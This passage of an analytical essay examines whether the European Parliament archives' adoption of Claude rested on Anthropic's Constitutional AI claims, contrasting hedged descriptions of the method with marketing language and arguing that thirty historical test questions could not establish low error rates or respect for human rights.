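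So officials did rely on the claim, but "based on" is too strong, because the evidence doesn't show that the claim decided their choice. According to ICCL, the unit also tried thirty test questions in French on Claude and on Amazon's Titan model, and the Parliament was already tied to Amazon's cloud service, which offers both. In Davies (2024), *An AI tool is making the European Parliament’s history easier to understand*, a news report on the launch, the unit's head, Ludovic Delépine, talks about keeping control of the system and protecting data, not about values.

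Some descriptions of Constitutional AI leave out the conditions its claim depends on. Stated carefully, the claim is that a trained system's answers will mostly respect the written principles if the model that gives feedback interprets them correctly and the system keeps following them in new situations. ICCL quotes Anthropic's explanation that being helpful, honest and harmless "seem to capture the majority of what we want" from an aligned AI, which is hedged by both "seem" and "majority". Anthropic's *European Parliament expands access to their archives with Claude*, a page for prospective customers, instead lists Constitutional AI as a feature "ensuring trustworthy and controlled use", and the Parliament's document also uses "ensures". Delépine (2025), *Future-proofing archives in the digital age*, treats the training method as a property of the product, attributing the tool's responsible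 answers to a model "that is constitutional AI" and to a temperature, the setting for randomness, of zero.

The thirty questions couldn't have restored the condition. Even if Claude had answered them all correctly, its error rate could still have been 9.5%, since a system with that error rate would get thirty in a row right about one time in twenty. In fact, it made at least one strange mistake when, asked about the first president of the European Commission, it answered "Robert Schuman 7", which ICCL thinks is a café's address. The European Parliament archives' annual report, the *2024 Jahresbericht*, records 7,865 natural-language questions that year, so an error rate of 9.5% would have meant about 750 wrong answers.

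Those questions also tested the tool's historical knowledge, which doesn't show how it handles human rights. Unless the Archives Unit ran other tests that ICCL didn't see, it could accurately have written in its files: "Anthropic trained this model on principles drawn partly from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and we have not tested whether its answers respect them."
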